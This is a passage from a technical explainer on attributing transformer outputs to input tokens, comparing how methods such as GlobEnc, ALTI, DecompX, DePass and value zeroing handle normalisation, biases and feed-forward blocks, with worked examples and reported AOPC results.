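| With first residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| With first residual connection and normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| With both residual connections and normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding the residual connection greatly improved the agreement. Adding the first normalisation then made it much worse, and adding the second restored it. The drop is odd and needs explaining, because including the first normalisation made the account of the attention block more complete.

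Modarressi and colleagues looked for the cause in the learned weights. A few entries of $\gamma$ lie at least three standard deviations from the average and have a large effect on a vector's length. Across layers, the outlier weights of the first normalisation correlated strongly and negatively with those of the second, and Modarressi and colleagues speculate that the two sets partly cancel. For instance, learned weights of 2 and 0.5 put A ahead of B in the earlier RMSNorm example, but a second normalisation with weights of 0.5 and 2 would put B ahead again. Measuring the vectors between the two normalisations would therefore give the wrong order.

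The drop also appeared within single layers, so multiplying the layers together did not cause it. To check this, Modarressi and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly each vector leaving a layer depends on each vector entering it. Computing the gradients took about two hours for 256 sentences, while computing all the attention-based and vector-based scores took five seconds.

Including both normalisations gives a modest overall gain of 0.03 to 0.06 over the residual connection alone. Agreement with gradients is weak evidence of faithfulness, since gradients are just another attribution method. The experiment does support the practical rule that scores based on vector length in BERT should be measured before the first normalisation or after the second, not between them.

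### What to do with the biases

A layer also adds constant vectors that are the same for every text. These include the output bias $b_O$, the $\beta$ of each normalisation and the biases of the feed-forward network. The value biases are also constant, even though the formula for $f^h$ divides them among tokens. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so its value bias adds the same vector to every position whatever the weights are. These constants don't come from any token, so how to attribute them is a matter of convention.

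The simplest choice is to leave the biases out. Kobayashi and colleagues dropped $\beta$ when they calculated mixing ratios, and GlobEnc does the same. This is reasonable for comparing the lengths of token contributions, but the contributions no longer add up to the model's vector or, at the end of the network, to its logit.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) instead keeps the biases as a separate entry alongside the tokens. The output bias passes through the normalisation as its own term, and $\beta$ is added to it afterwards. The token contributions and the bias entry together sum to the attention block's output.

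The remaining choice is to share the biases among the tokens. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, do this with a rule they call AbsDot. If $v_j$ is token $j$'s part just before the model adds a bias $b$, the token receives the fraction $\omega_j$ of that bias:

$$\omega_j = \frac{|b \cdot v_j|}{\sum_k |b \cdot v_k|}, \qquad v_j' = v_j + \omega_j b$$

The dot product is large in magnitude for long vectors that point along the bias or against it. A padding token with a zero vector gets none of the bias. Modarressi and colleagues chose the rule after preliminary tests but report no results for the alternatives.

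Suppose the model adds a bias of $(0.5, -0.5)$ to the running example. The absolute dot products of the bias with A's and B's parts are 0.3 and 0.6, so A receives a third of the bias and B two thirds. A's part changes from $(0.6, 0)$ to $(0.77, -0.17)$, and B's from $(0, 1.2)$ to $(0.33, 0.87)$. The two parts now add up to the full vector, $(1.1, 0.7)$.

The new parts can also change the sign of a token's effect. If a class's score were the second number, A would have contributed nothing to it before the sharing and would now contribute −0.17. A reader would conclude that A counts against the class, even though the negative number comes entirely from the bias.

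Modarressi and colleagues see the effect on signs as an advantage. In one MNLI example, sharing the biases among the tokens did not change their ranking but moved the zero point, so that tokens supporting the prediction had positive scores and tokens opposing it had negative ones. Sharing the biases also corrected the disproportionately large scores that separators had when the biases were left out.

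The masking tests give little reason to prefer either version. AOPC on SST-2 was 0.627 with the biases shared out and 0.635 without them. Sharing them out also gave slightly lower AOPC on MNLI (0.703 against 0.705) and HateXplain (0.612 against 0.615), but higher AOPC on QNLI, a question-answering dataset (0.453 against 0.437). These tests never mask special tokens, so they can't show whether the corrected separator scores are more faithful. Completeness holds whether the biases are shared out or kept as a separate entry. If they are shared out, the signs of scores near zero may depend on the sharing rule. A separate entry avoids that problem but makes the explanation less tidy.

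### Length or distance

However a method handles the biases, it has to turn each vector into a number to give each token a single score within a layer. The methods so far have used the L2 norm, which is the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Ferrando and colleagues raised two objections to using this norm.

First, length ignores direction. The output vectors at different positions in a transformer tend to point in similar directions, but their parts point in much more varied directions, especially in early layers. A long part may point away from the output it helps to form. Their second objection is that trained models have unusually large values in a few dimensions, which dominate the L2 norm because it squares the entries. For example, $(5, 0, 0, 0)$ has an L2 norm of 5 and $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ has one of 4, but their L1 norms, which add up the absolute values,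 are 5 and 8.

Their method, ALTI, scores a part by how close it comes to the whole output of the attention block. It measures the L1 distance between the two and subtracts it from the L1 norm of the output. Negative results become zero, and the remaining scores are rescaled to add up to 1:

$$d_{i,j} = \|z_i - z_{i,j}\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{score}_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0,\; \|z_i\|_1 - d_{i,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \|z_i\|_1 - d_{i,k})}$$

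For each entry, a part's score rises as the part's value moves from zero towards the output's value. The score falls if the part's value overshoots the output's or has the opposite sign.

In the running example the two measures agree, because ALTI gives A one third and B two thirds. They disagree when large contributions cancel. Suppose that three tokens, P, Q and R, add up to $(1, 2)$, which has an L1 norm of 3:

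| Token | Vector | L2 norm | L1 distance to output | ALTI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $(4, 0)$ | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Q | $(-3, 0)$ | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| R | $(0, 2)$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

R is the shortest vector but receives the entire ALTI score. This is reasonable for finding the part that most resembles the output, but misleading for finding what the output depends on, since removing P would change its first entry from 1 to −3.

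In practice the distance score did much better. Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scored tokens from SST-2 sentences and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability, a test similar to AOPC. With the layers combined in the same way each time, they compared the three scores:

| Average drop in probability | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.134 | 0.168 | 0.157 |
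| L2 distance | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| L1 distance (ALTI) | 0.317 | 0.269 | 0.332 |

Switching from length to distance improved the results more than switching from L2 to L1 in all three models, so the objection about direction seems to be the more important of the two. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to length, because these L2 norms come from just after the first normalisation, where GlobEnc's correlations fell sharply. With both normalisations, GlobEnc reached 0.174 on the same test with BERT, which is better than 0.134 but still far below ALTI.

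Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made a negligible difference. The clash between the two normalisations may therefore mainly affect methods that measure length, though no experiment here isolates the cause. Methods that pass whole vectors to the next component can postpone choosing a measure, and they keep P's 4 and Q's −3 for later components to act on.

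## Splitting the feed-forward block among the tokens

Unlike the layer's other components, the feed-forward network doesn't split exactly by token, because it applies a nonlinear function to the mixture. Methods that include it need a rule for dividing its output among the tokens. Several rules exist, and they can produce different token rankings.

### What a neuron does to the mixture

The feed-forward network is a collection of neurons. Neuron $k$ takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its own column $w_k$ of $W_1$, adds a bias and applies the activation function $g$. It then multiplies its own row $o_k$ of $W_2$ by the result:

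$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = \sum_k g(S_k)\,o_k + b_2, \qquad S_k = z \cdot w_k + b_{1,k}$$

If $z$ is a sum of token parts $z_j$, each part contributes $a_j = z_j \cdot w_k$ to the neuron's input, and these contributions plus the bias equal $S_k$. The multiplication by $o_k$ and the sum over neurons also distribute over the parts. The only remaining problem is how to divide $g(S_k)$ among the parts.

In the running example, position B's vector after attention is $(0.6, 1.2)$, the sum of $(0.6, 0)$ from A and $(0, 1.2)$ from B. Suppose the block has a neuron with input weights $(3, -1)$, output weights $(1, 0)$, no bias, and a ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero. A's part contributes $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ to the neuron's input and B's part contributes $-1.2$, so the input is 0.6 and the neuron's output is also 0.6. A second neuron, with input weights $(-3, 1)$, has an input of $-0.6$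 and outputs 0. The block's output is therefore $(0.6, 0)$, and the residual connection brings the total to $(1.2, 1.2)$.

The block takes input from only one position, but it changes what each token contributes there. B's part is twice as long as A's in the block's input, but the first neuron is active only because of A, and B's part lowers the neuron's input. Dividing the neuron's output in proportion to the lengths of the input parts would attribute two thirds of it to B, even though B's part reduced it.

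Applying the activation function to each part separately doesn't work either. It would give A 1.8 and B 0, and their sum is three times the neuron's actual output. In general $g(a + b)$ differs from $g(a) + g(b)$, so the separately transformed parts don't add up to the vector that the model computes.

### The ratio rule

In DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues multiply every part by the same number, the neuron's output divided by its input:

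$$\text{share of token } j = \frac{g(S)}{S}\,a_j$$

The shares add up to $g(S)$ because the $a_j$ add up to $S$. On a graph of the activation function, the rule replaces the curve with a straight line from the origin through $(S, g(S))$.

For common activation functions, the ratio is a number from 0 to 1 that measures what fraction of $S$ the neuron passes on. With ReLU it is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. BERT uses GELU, defined as $g(S) = S\,\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the ratio is $\Phi(S)$. Llama uses SiLU, which is $S$ times a sigmoid, so the ratio is that sigmoid. The rule uses the same ratio for all tokens.

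Modarressi and colleagues assumed that the activation function passes through the origin and never decreases. The first condition keeps the ratio from growing without limit when $S$ is close to zero. GELU breaks the second because it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. They ignored the dip because the values there are small. It is harmless anyway because GELU's ratio, $\Phi(S)$, is always positive, so the rule never reverses the sign of a token's input. They also considered giving each part its own slope, which might follow the curve more closely, but thought this would need more justification.

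In the example, the ratio is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. A receives 1.8 from the first neuron and B receives $-1.2$. With the residual connection, A's part becomes $(2.4, 0)$ and B's becomes $(-1.2, 1.2)$. Their lengths are 2.40 and 1.70, so A's part is now longer than B's.

### Integrated gradients give the same answer

Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed the feed-forward block with integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to attribute a whole network's output to its inputs. The method moves the inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient for each input along the way, and multiplies that average by the input's change from the baseline. The contributions add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and at the baseline. Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method only to the activation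 function, with zero as the baseline.

For one neuron, the straight path multiplies every part by $t$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The neuron's input along the path is therefore $tS$. Since the function depends only on the sum of the parts, its derivative with respect to each part is the same, $g'(tS)$. The share of token $j$ is

$$a_j \int_0^1 g'(tS)\,dt = a_j \left[\frac{g(tS)}{S}\right]_{t=0}^{t=1} = a_j\,\frac{g(S) - g(0)}{S}$$

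When $g(0) = 0$, as with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, this is exactly the ratio rule. If $S = 0$, the ratio is undefined, but for a smooth $g$ the integral still equals $a_j\,g'(0)$, which is $a_j/2$ for GELU and SiLU.

The two rules therefore produce the same numbers when given the same parts. Kobayashi and colleagues had described DecompX's treatment of the activation function as a "coarse linear approximation" and their own as free of approximation, and they left the effect of the difference to future work. In practice, their own method was approximate, because they evaluated the integral numerically. Dividing $g(S)$ by $S$ is faster and avoids the numerical error.

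The reduced computation matters because Kobayashi and colleagues found that their running time rose steeply with text length in the larger BERT models, and they warned that the analysis would be computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters. The shortcut removes the integration, but it still requires multiplying a separate vector for every pair of tokens by both weight matrices, which is the other main source of computation.

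### Biases inside the activation function

The two methods differ in how they handle biases. The neuron's input $S$ includes its own bias and any constant terms from the attention block. Kobayashi and colleagues treat all of these as one extra part, which passes through the activation function as a token's part would. Its share of the output stays in a separate bias entry, to which they add $b_2$. Modarressi and colleagues divide the bias among the tokens with AbsDot before applying the ratio, and divide $b_2$ the same way afterwards.

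Suppose the first neuron in the example has a bias of 0.6 and the second has none. The first neuron's input and output both rise to 1.2, so their ratio is still 1. If the bias has its own entry, A receives 1.8, B receives $-1.2$ and the bias receives 0.6. AbsDot instead compares the bias with each token's inputs to the two neurons and assigns 60% of it to A and 40% to B, so A receives 2.16 and B receives $-0.96$. The entries add up to 1.2 in both cases.

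A bias can also affect the tokens' shares without receiving a share itself. If the first neuron's bias were $-0.7$, its input would be $-0.1$, ReLU would turn it off, and A's 1.8 and B's $-1.2$ would both become zero. The token parts alone sum to 0.6, so a ratio computed from them would wrongly treat the neuron as on. The ratio therefore has to use the full input $S$, even in an analysis that leaves biases out of the final scores.

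### Neurons that one token keeps off

The second neuron in the example stays off because of A. B's part alone would give it an input of 1.2 and switch it on, but A's part contributes $-1.8$. The ratio rule and integrated gradients both miss this effect and give both tokens zero. The ratio rule does so because it divides an output of zero, and integrated gradients do so because the neuron stays off along the entire path from zero to the actual input.

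Shapley values, which come from game theory, do record it. A token's Shapley value is the change in output when that token is added, averaged over every order in which the tokens can be added one at a time. If B is added first, the second neuron's output rises to 1.2, then falls back to zero when A is added. If A is added first, the output stays at zero throughout. The averages are 0.6 for B and $-0.6$ for A, which still add up to zero. For the first neuron, the Shapley values are 1.2 for A and $-0.6$ for B, compared with 1.8 and $-1.2$ under the ratio rule.

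The obstacle to using Shapley values is computing time, because the number of token combinations doubles with each extra token. Kobayashi and colleagues tried one exact and two approximate ways of computing the values in BERT-tiny, which has only two layers. All three took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token text, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

On ten short film-review sentences, Shapley values and integrated gradients gave similar estimates of how much each component of the block changes the token-to-token maps. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that the choice of method probably did not affect their findings. This is reassuring for their averages, but such a small sample from a very small model is weak evidence about the scores of individual tokens.

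### The softmax rule

DePass, the method of Hong and colleagues, divides a neuron's output in another way. It applies a softmax to the numbers that the parts supply to the neuron and uses the results as shares:

$$\text{share of token } j = \frac{\exp(a_j)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)}\;g(S)$$

The fractions add up to 1, so the shares again add up to $g(S)$. For the first neuron in the example, the fractions are 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, so A receives 0.57 and B receives 0.03.

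Hong and colleagues also tested a rule that subtracts the smallest input from all of them and then divides by the total. In the example this leaves A with 3.0 and B with 0, so A receives the entire 0.6. After the residual connection, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | A's part | B's part | Length of A's | Length of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | $(0.6, 0)$ | $(0, 1.2)$ | 0.60 | 1.20 |
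| Ratio or integrated gradients | $(2.4, 0)$ | $(-1.2, 1.2)$ | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| Subtract the smallest | $(1.2, 0)$ | $(0, 1.2)$ | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Softmax | $(1.17, 0)$ | $(0.03, 1.2)$ | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Under every rule, the two parts after the block add up to $(1.2, 1.2)$, the vector that the model computes. But A is ahead under the ratio rule, B is narrowly ahead under the softmax rule, and they tie under the other rule. Completeness, the requirement that the parts add up to the model's vector, therefore can't show which split is right, because any fractions that add up to 1 satisfy it. Choosing among the rules requires some other property or a test of faithfulness.

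#### Tokens that supply nothing

One such property is that a token supplying nothing to a neuron should receive none of its output. The ratio rule has this property, since $a_j = 0$ gives a share of zero. The softmax rule doesn't. Because $\exp(0) = 1$, a part with zero input receives the fraction

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)}$$

If we add to the example a third token C whose part supplies nothing to the first neuron, C receives 14% of the neuron's output, B receives 4%, and A's share falls from 95% to 82%. With 100 such tokens, they would together receive 94% and A would receive 6%. Real neurons may have larger inputs, which would concentrate the shares more, but the example shows how a long text can shrink the share of the token that switched a neuron on.

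In text generators, many parts are exactly zero because the attention mask keeps later tokens out of earlier positions. The formula in the DePass paper still sums over all the parts, so applied literally, it would assign some of the earlier position's feed-forward output to tokens the model had not yet read. Hong and colleagues compare normalisation rules in an appendix but do not discuss parts with zero input there.

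An implementation can avoid the problem by excluding later tokens before it applies the softmax, but this would not help with earlier tokens whose parts supply little or nothing to a neuron. In TsinghuaC3I's *DePass Attribution Toolkit*, the public code for the method, the rule is a setting, and the documentation's example sets it to softmax. A user can check the output by confirming that every later token has a zero vector at every earlier position.

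#### Signs and word pieces

The softmax rule also does not distinguish between raising a neuron's input and lowering it. All its fractions are positive, so in the example B receives a small positive share of an output that it reduced. The output can also be negative, since SiLU turns an input of $-1$ into about $-0.27$. If one token supplied 1 and another supplied $-2$, the softmax rule would assign 95% of that negative output to the first token, even though it raised the input. The ratio rule would give the first token 0.27 and the second $-0.54$.

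Under the softmax rule, a token's score can also depend on how the analyst groups the text. When a word consists of several pieces, the analyst can split the output among the pieces or treat the word as one part from the start. With the ratio rule and the biases kept separate, the word's contribution is the sum of its pieces' contributions, but this does not hold for a softmax because $\exp(a + b)$ is not $\exp(a) + \exp(b)$.

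In an example from Hong and colleagues, the prompt is about which continent Catalonia belongs to. The pieces "Catal" and "onia" scored 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43, but the name scored 6.38 when the researchers treated it as one part. The total over the prompt stayed the same apart from rounding, so other tokens must have gained what the name lost. Five of them each gained between 0.17 and 0.23, whether their original score was 1.15 or 13.06, while the start token's score didn't change. The nearly equal gains suggest that much of a small score may be a minimum share that a token receives just for being one of the parts.

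#### Evidence in favour of softmax

Hong and colleagues acknowledge the softmax rule's "heuristic origin" and defend the rule by its results. They compared it with the subtraction rule and with a proportional rule that appears to be the ratio rule, using prompts in which Llama-2-7b-chat must complete a known fact. They measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer after masking the highest-scored tokens, where a larger change is better, and after keeping only those tokens, where a smaller change is better.

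| Change in probability of the correct answer (%) | Softmax | Subtract the smallest | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of tokens masked | 80.8 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Top 50% of tokens masked | 98.2 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
| Only top 50% of tokens kept | 81.6 | 87.7 | 92.3 |
| Only top 90% of tokens kept | 43.5 | 54.9 | 71.6 |

The softmax rule did best in every row, and beat the proportional rule by more than 20 percentage points in the first. The comparison covers only one model and one dataset of short prompts, so we can infer little from it about how the rule behaves on long texts, where the minimum shares should matter more. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss just because the proportional rule has neater mathematics.

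The gap may arise because the ratio rule can create large contributions that cancel. If one part supplies 100.6 to a ReLU neuron and another supplies $-100$, the neuron's output is 0.6, but the shares are 100.6 and $-100$. Later layers then multiply both shares. The softmax rule never gives a token more than the neuron's whole output, which may keep the scores more stable over many layers. No experiment here tests this explanation.

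### Gated feed-forward blocks

The rules so far assume that a neuron has one input. In Llama-class models each neuron has two, because the block computes two numbers from the same vector and multiplies them. This design is called SwiGLU, and Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, write it without biases as

$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = \big(g(zW_G) \odot zW_U\big)\,W_D$$

Here $g$ is SiLU, $W_G$ is the gate projection, $W_U$ is the up projection, and $W_D$ maps the product back to the dimension of the residual stream. A single neuron outputs $g(G)\,U$, where $G$ is its gate projection value and $U$ is its up projection value. Both are sums over tokens, and token $j$ contributes $G_j$ to $G$ and $U_j$ to $U$.

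One can hold the gate fixed and split the other branch, or hold the other branch fixed and apply the ratio rule to the gate:

$$\text{gate fixed: } g(G)\,U_j \qquad\qquad \text{up branch fixed: } \frac{g(G)}{G}\,G_j\,U$$

Each version adds up to the neuron's output, so using both would count that output twice. Jantsch and colleagues therefore weight the two branches, with weights that sum to 1. They apply these splits working backwards from the chosen token's logit, but a forward split involves the same choice of what to hold fixed.

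The choice can greatly change a token's share. Suppose a gated neuron in the running example has gate weights $(3, -1)$ and up-branch weights $(0, 1)$, and uses ReLU instead of SiLU to keep the numbers simple. The gate is then 0.6, the up branch is 1.2, and the output is 0.72.

| What the split holds fixed | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| The gate | 0 | 0.72 |
| The up branch | 2.16 | −1.44 |
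| Each in turn, with weights of one half | 1.08 | −0.36 |

With the gate fixed, B gets the whole attribution because only B's part reaches the up branch. But the gate is open only because of A. Holding the up branch fixed instead shows A's role, and it makes B's share negative because B's part pushes the gate towards closing. In the terms of Jantsch and colleagues, A supplies the control, through the gate, and B supplies the content, through the up branch.

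An advantage of holding the gate fixed is consistency, since these methods also hold attention weights fixed. The gate becomes another fixed multiplier, so the whole layer is linear for the given text.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* demonstrates this with Qwen 3 14B. The paper treats the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors as constants when computing the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input vectors. Multiplying the inputs by this matrix closely reproduced the model's output vector. This confirms that the parts add up to the output, but they still leave out A's role in opening the gate.

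Kobayashi and colleagues list SwiGLU among the functions that integrated gradients can handle. That is true, but the shortcut $g(S)/S$ no longer suffices, because the path from zero now scales both branches at once. Applying the product rule and then integrating by parts gives

$$\mu\,g(G)\,U_j + (1 - \mu)\,\frac{g(G)}{G}\,G_j\,U, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{g(G)}\int_0^1 g(tG)\,dt$$

So integrated gradients also produce a weighted mixture of the two splits, and the activation function determines the weights. With a ReLU gate that is on, $\mu$ is exactly one half, as in the last row of the table. With SiLU, $\mu$ lies between about 0.44 and 0.50 for positive $G$, so equal weights are a close approximation. For strongly negative $G$ the mixture is awkward because the gate's weight becomes negative. At $G = -3$, $\mu$ is about 1.5 and the gate's weight is about $-0.5$.

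The softmax rule requires the same choice, though less obviously. Hong and colleagues state the rule for a neuron with one input projection, but the neurons in the Llama models they test have two. Anyone implementing the rule has to decide whether to compute the shares from the gate, the up branch or their product, and the example suggests that this decision could matter as much as the softmax.

### Value zeroing

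Instead of dividing the layer's output, one can remove a token's contribution to attention, run the real layer again and measure the change. Mohebbi and colleagues proposed this in 2023 in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* and called it value zeroing. As Modarressi and colleagues describe the method, it sets one token's value vector to zero within a layer and calculates the cosine distance between the new output and the original. If $y_i^{\neg j}$ is the output at position $i$ without token $j$'s value vector, the score before any rescaling is

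$$1 - \cos\big(y_i,\; y_i^{\neg j}\big)$$

Value zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. The changed mixture of value vectors then passes through the actual residual connection, normalisation and feed-forward network, so the method needs no rule for the activation function and works on gated blocks without modification.

In the running example, zeroing A's value vector removes $(0.6, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 1.2)$ at position B. The first neuron switches off and the second, now receiving 1.2, switches on. If the second neuron writes to $(0, 1)$, the block's output is $(0, 2.4)$ instead of $(1.2, 1.2)$. The cosine distance between these outputs is 0.29. Because the second neuron's activation is recomputed, the calculation accounts for A's role in keeping it off, which the ratio and softmax rules both left out.

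Zeroing B's own value vector has much less effect, because it removes only the $(0, 0.2)$ that B received from itself through attention. The residual connection still supplies $(0, 1)$, so the input to the feed-forward network becomes $(0.6, 1)$ and the output becomes $(1.4, 1)$. The distance is 0.01. A's score is more than twenty times B's, but the two scores can't be compared the way the lengths of contribution vectors can. A's score covers everything that A brought to the position in this layer, while B's leaves out the residual connection, which supplied most of B's part. Any comparison with a contribution-vector method therefore needs to treat a position's score for itself separately.

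Cosine distance also ignores length. If the second neuron had stayed off, zeroing A would have produced $(0, 1.2)$, which points in the same direction as $(0, 2.4)$ and gives the same score of 0.29. The layer run includes the second neuron's activity, but in this case the score doesn't reflect it. The length of the difference between the outputs would.

Value zeroing's scores have no sign and don't add up to the layer's output, so they can't divide a logit into evidence for and against an answer. The method also returns one number per pair of tokens instead of a vector that the next layer could process. Covering a whole network requires combining the scores from separate layers, and Modarressi and colleagues criticised how Mohebbi's whole-network experiment combined them.

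Value zeroing doesn't take much less computation than splitting. It runs the feed-forward network once for every pair of tokens, while splitting multiplies one part for every pair by the same matrices. Value zeroing needs less memory, since it can discard each altered output after computing its score. Alongside the other methods, it is mainly useful for checking a single layer. If zeroing a token's value vector changes the output a lot but the token's contribution vector is short, the token may be acting mainly by keeping a neuron inactive or opening a gate.

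## How much the feed-forward block changes the attribution

Splitting the feed-forward block takes extra computation and requires choosing between rules, so it matters how much it changes the token scores. Two groups have measured this, and their results seem at first to disagree. Kobayashi and colleagues examined single layers and found that the rest of the block cancels much of the feed-forward network's effect. When Modarressi and colleagues left the network out of attributions for whole models, the scores usually became less faithful, sometimes much less.

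### Comparing maps before and after each component

Kobayashi and colleagues computed a token-to-token map after each step of the feed-forward block. Each cell holds the length of one contribution vector, and they used integrated gradients to decompose the activation function. To compare two maps, they flattened each into a list and calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between the lists. They then averaged $1 - \rho$ over all texts. A value of 0 means the component left the order of the cells unchanged, and a value of 1 means the orders before and after it are unrelated.

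They applied this measure to 11 masked language models (nine versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa) and to two small text generators, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million. The texts were the 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues used and 872 film-review sentences from SST-2. The averages below are for Wikipedia. The other models and the film reviews gave similar results.

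| Average change in the map over all layers ($1 - \rho$) | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Normalisation | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The effects differ greatly between layers, which the averages do not show. In BERT-base, the feed-forward network changed the map most in layer 3 and in layers 9 to 11, and normalisation changed it most in layers 10 and 11. In GPT-2, the feed-forward network changed the map most in the early layers. Kobayashi and colleagues note that other work had also found early feed-forward networks influential in text generators, but they do not explain why BERT differs.

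These rank correlations are hard to interpret because they count a swap between two tiny contributions as much as a swap between two large ones, and most cells in a long text are small. The ranking also covers the whole map, so a component that doubled every vector at one position would appear to change the attribution even though each token's share at that position stayed the same. Ranking the cells within each row would avoid this second problem.

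The figures for the network, 0.21 and 0.15, also describe its output before the residual connection adds the input back, and no later component receives that output alone. They therefore measure how differently the network treats the tokens in its input, and the vector that leaves the layer may change much less.

### Which token pairs gain

Kobayashi and colleagues also examined which contributions the feed-forward network strengthens. In each layer, they rescaled the maps from before and after the network so that each column added up to 1, subtracted the earlier map from the later one, and took the 50 pairs with the largest increases.

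Many of these pairs belong together as words or phrases. In the first layer of BERT-base, the network strengthened the contribution of "soap" to the position of "opera" and of "week" to the word piece "night". In the first layer of GPT-2, it strengthened the contribution of "stud" to "ies" and of "begin" to "ning", the pieces of "studies" and "beginning". BERT's layer 6 did the same for "Colin" and "Fleming". The pairs in later layers were more varied. Layer 9 linked "she" with "teacher", and layer 11 linked repetitions of a word, such as two occurrences of "highway".

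How often two tokens occur together explains little about which pairs the network strengthens. Kobayashi and colleagues found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.14 between co-occurrence and the increase in a pair's contribution.

The linguistic description is less secure. The researchers chose their seven categories after looking at strongly amplified pairs, and a single author labelled the pairs. They also compared the results with random pairs and neighbouring tokens, so the pattern is unlikely to be just a result of how the categories were chosen. But 50 pairs per layer are a tiny fraction of the pairs in 992 texts. They show the network's most extreme effects, and a typical pair may look quite different.

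### How the rest of the block cancels the effect

Kobayashi and colleagues found that in most layers, the vector on the residual path was more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output. When the longer vector dominates the sum of the two, the contributions tend to return to the order they had before the network.

A small change to the running example shows this happening. Position B enters the block as $(0.6, 0)$ from A plus $(0, 1.2)$ from B. Suppose that the first neuron has output weights of $(0.25, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, so that the network writes only a quarter as much. Its output is then $(0.15, 0)$, and the residual vector is about nine times as long. Under the ratio rule, the lengths of the two parts are:

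| At position B | A's part | B's part |
|---|---|---|
| Before the block | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Network's output alone | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| After the residual connection | 1.05 | 1.24 |

The network's output alone puts A ahead, but adding the residual connection puts B ahead again. A rank-based measure would show no change at this position over the two steps combined, even though A's part has gone from half the length of B's to 85% of it.

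The example also shows that the length of the network's output is a poor guide to its effect on attribution, because large contributions from different tokens can offset each other. The output is short partly because A's contribution of 0.45 and B's of −0.30 oppose each other, but 0.45 is still a large addition to the 0.6 that A had on entering the block.

Normalisation cancels the effect in another way. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the feed-forward network produces unusually large values in a few dimensions, and that the normalisation's learned weights tend to shrink those same dimensions. When they left 1% of the dimensions out of their calculation of the network's effect, the average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. Both models use 768-dimensional vectors, so about eight dimensions account for most of the measured change.

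This is partly because the vectors are measured by their L2 norm, which is consistent with the objection Ferrando and colleagues raised. In GPT-2 especially, the feed-forward network barely reorders the contributions once those few dimensions are removed.

What the feed-forward network writes to a dimension can still affect the attribution after normalisation shrinks that dimension. In the original running example, where the first neuron writes to $(1, 0)$, the parts after the residual connection are $(2.4, 0)$ for A and $(-1.2, 1.2)$ for B. RMSNorm with learned weights of 0.1 and 1 reduces their lengths to 0.20 and 1.00, so B's part is again much longer. Without the feed-forward network, the same normalisation would have made A's part a twentieth as long as B's instead of a fifth.

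The placement of the normalisation also matters. In BERT, all later components receive the shrunken values, but in GPT-2, a Pre-LN model, the residual path keeps the large values, which a later component with different normalisation weights can still use. An effect that seems to cancel at one point in a Pre-LN model may therefore reappear later.

Kobayashi and colleagues take the cancellation as a sign of possible redundancy in the transformer layer. If the feed-forward block's effect on attribution were largely redundant, leaving the block out of an attribution method should have little effect on the results.

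### Leaving the network out of an attribution

Modarressi and colleagues tested the feed-forward block's effect on attribution in fine-tuned BERT-base models. They added the block to GlobEnc, which combines layers by multiplying matrices of vector lengths, and removed it from DecompX, which carries whole vectors from layer to layer. The table gives AOPC, averaged over different proportions of masked tokens.

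| AOPC (higher is better) | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc without the network | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with it | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| DecompX without the network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX with it | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Including the feed-forward network improved GlobEnc's AOPC on every dataset, though never by more than 0.035. Modarressi and colleagues also masked the tokens with the lowest scores, which should hardly affect the prediction. With the feed-forward network included, the average drop in probability shrank from 0.111 to 0.087 on SST-2, and it also shrank on the other three datasets. Finally, they trained new BERT models on only the highest-scored tokens, keeping 20% of each single sentence or 40% of each sentence pair. Including the feed-forward network in the scores raised performance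 from 72.4 to 79.0 on SST-2 and from 70.4 to 75.2 on MNLI.

The feed-forward block mattered far more in DecompX on three of the datasets. Including it raised AOPC by 0.133 on SST-2, 0.102 on MNLI and 0.066 on HateXplain, but by only 0.001 on QNLI. Masking the top-scored tokens on QNLI reduced the classifier's accuracy slightly more when DecompX ignored the block (to 56.0%, compared with 57.5% when it was included), which counts in favour of leaving it out. Modarressi and colleagues do not explain why QNLI differs.

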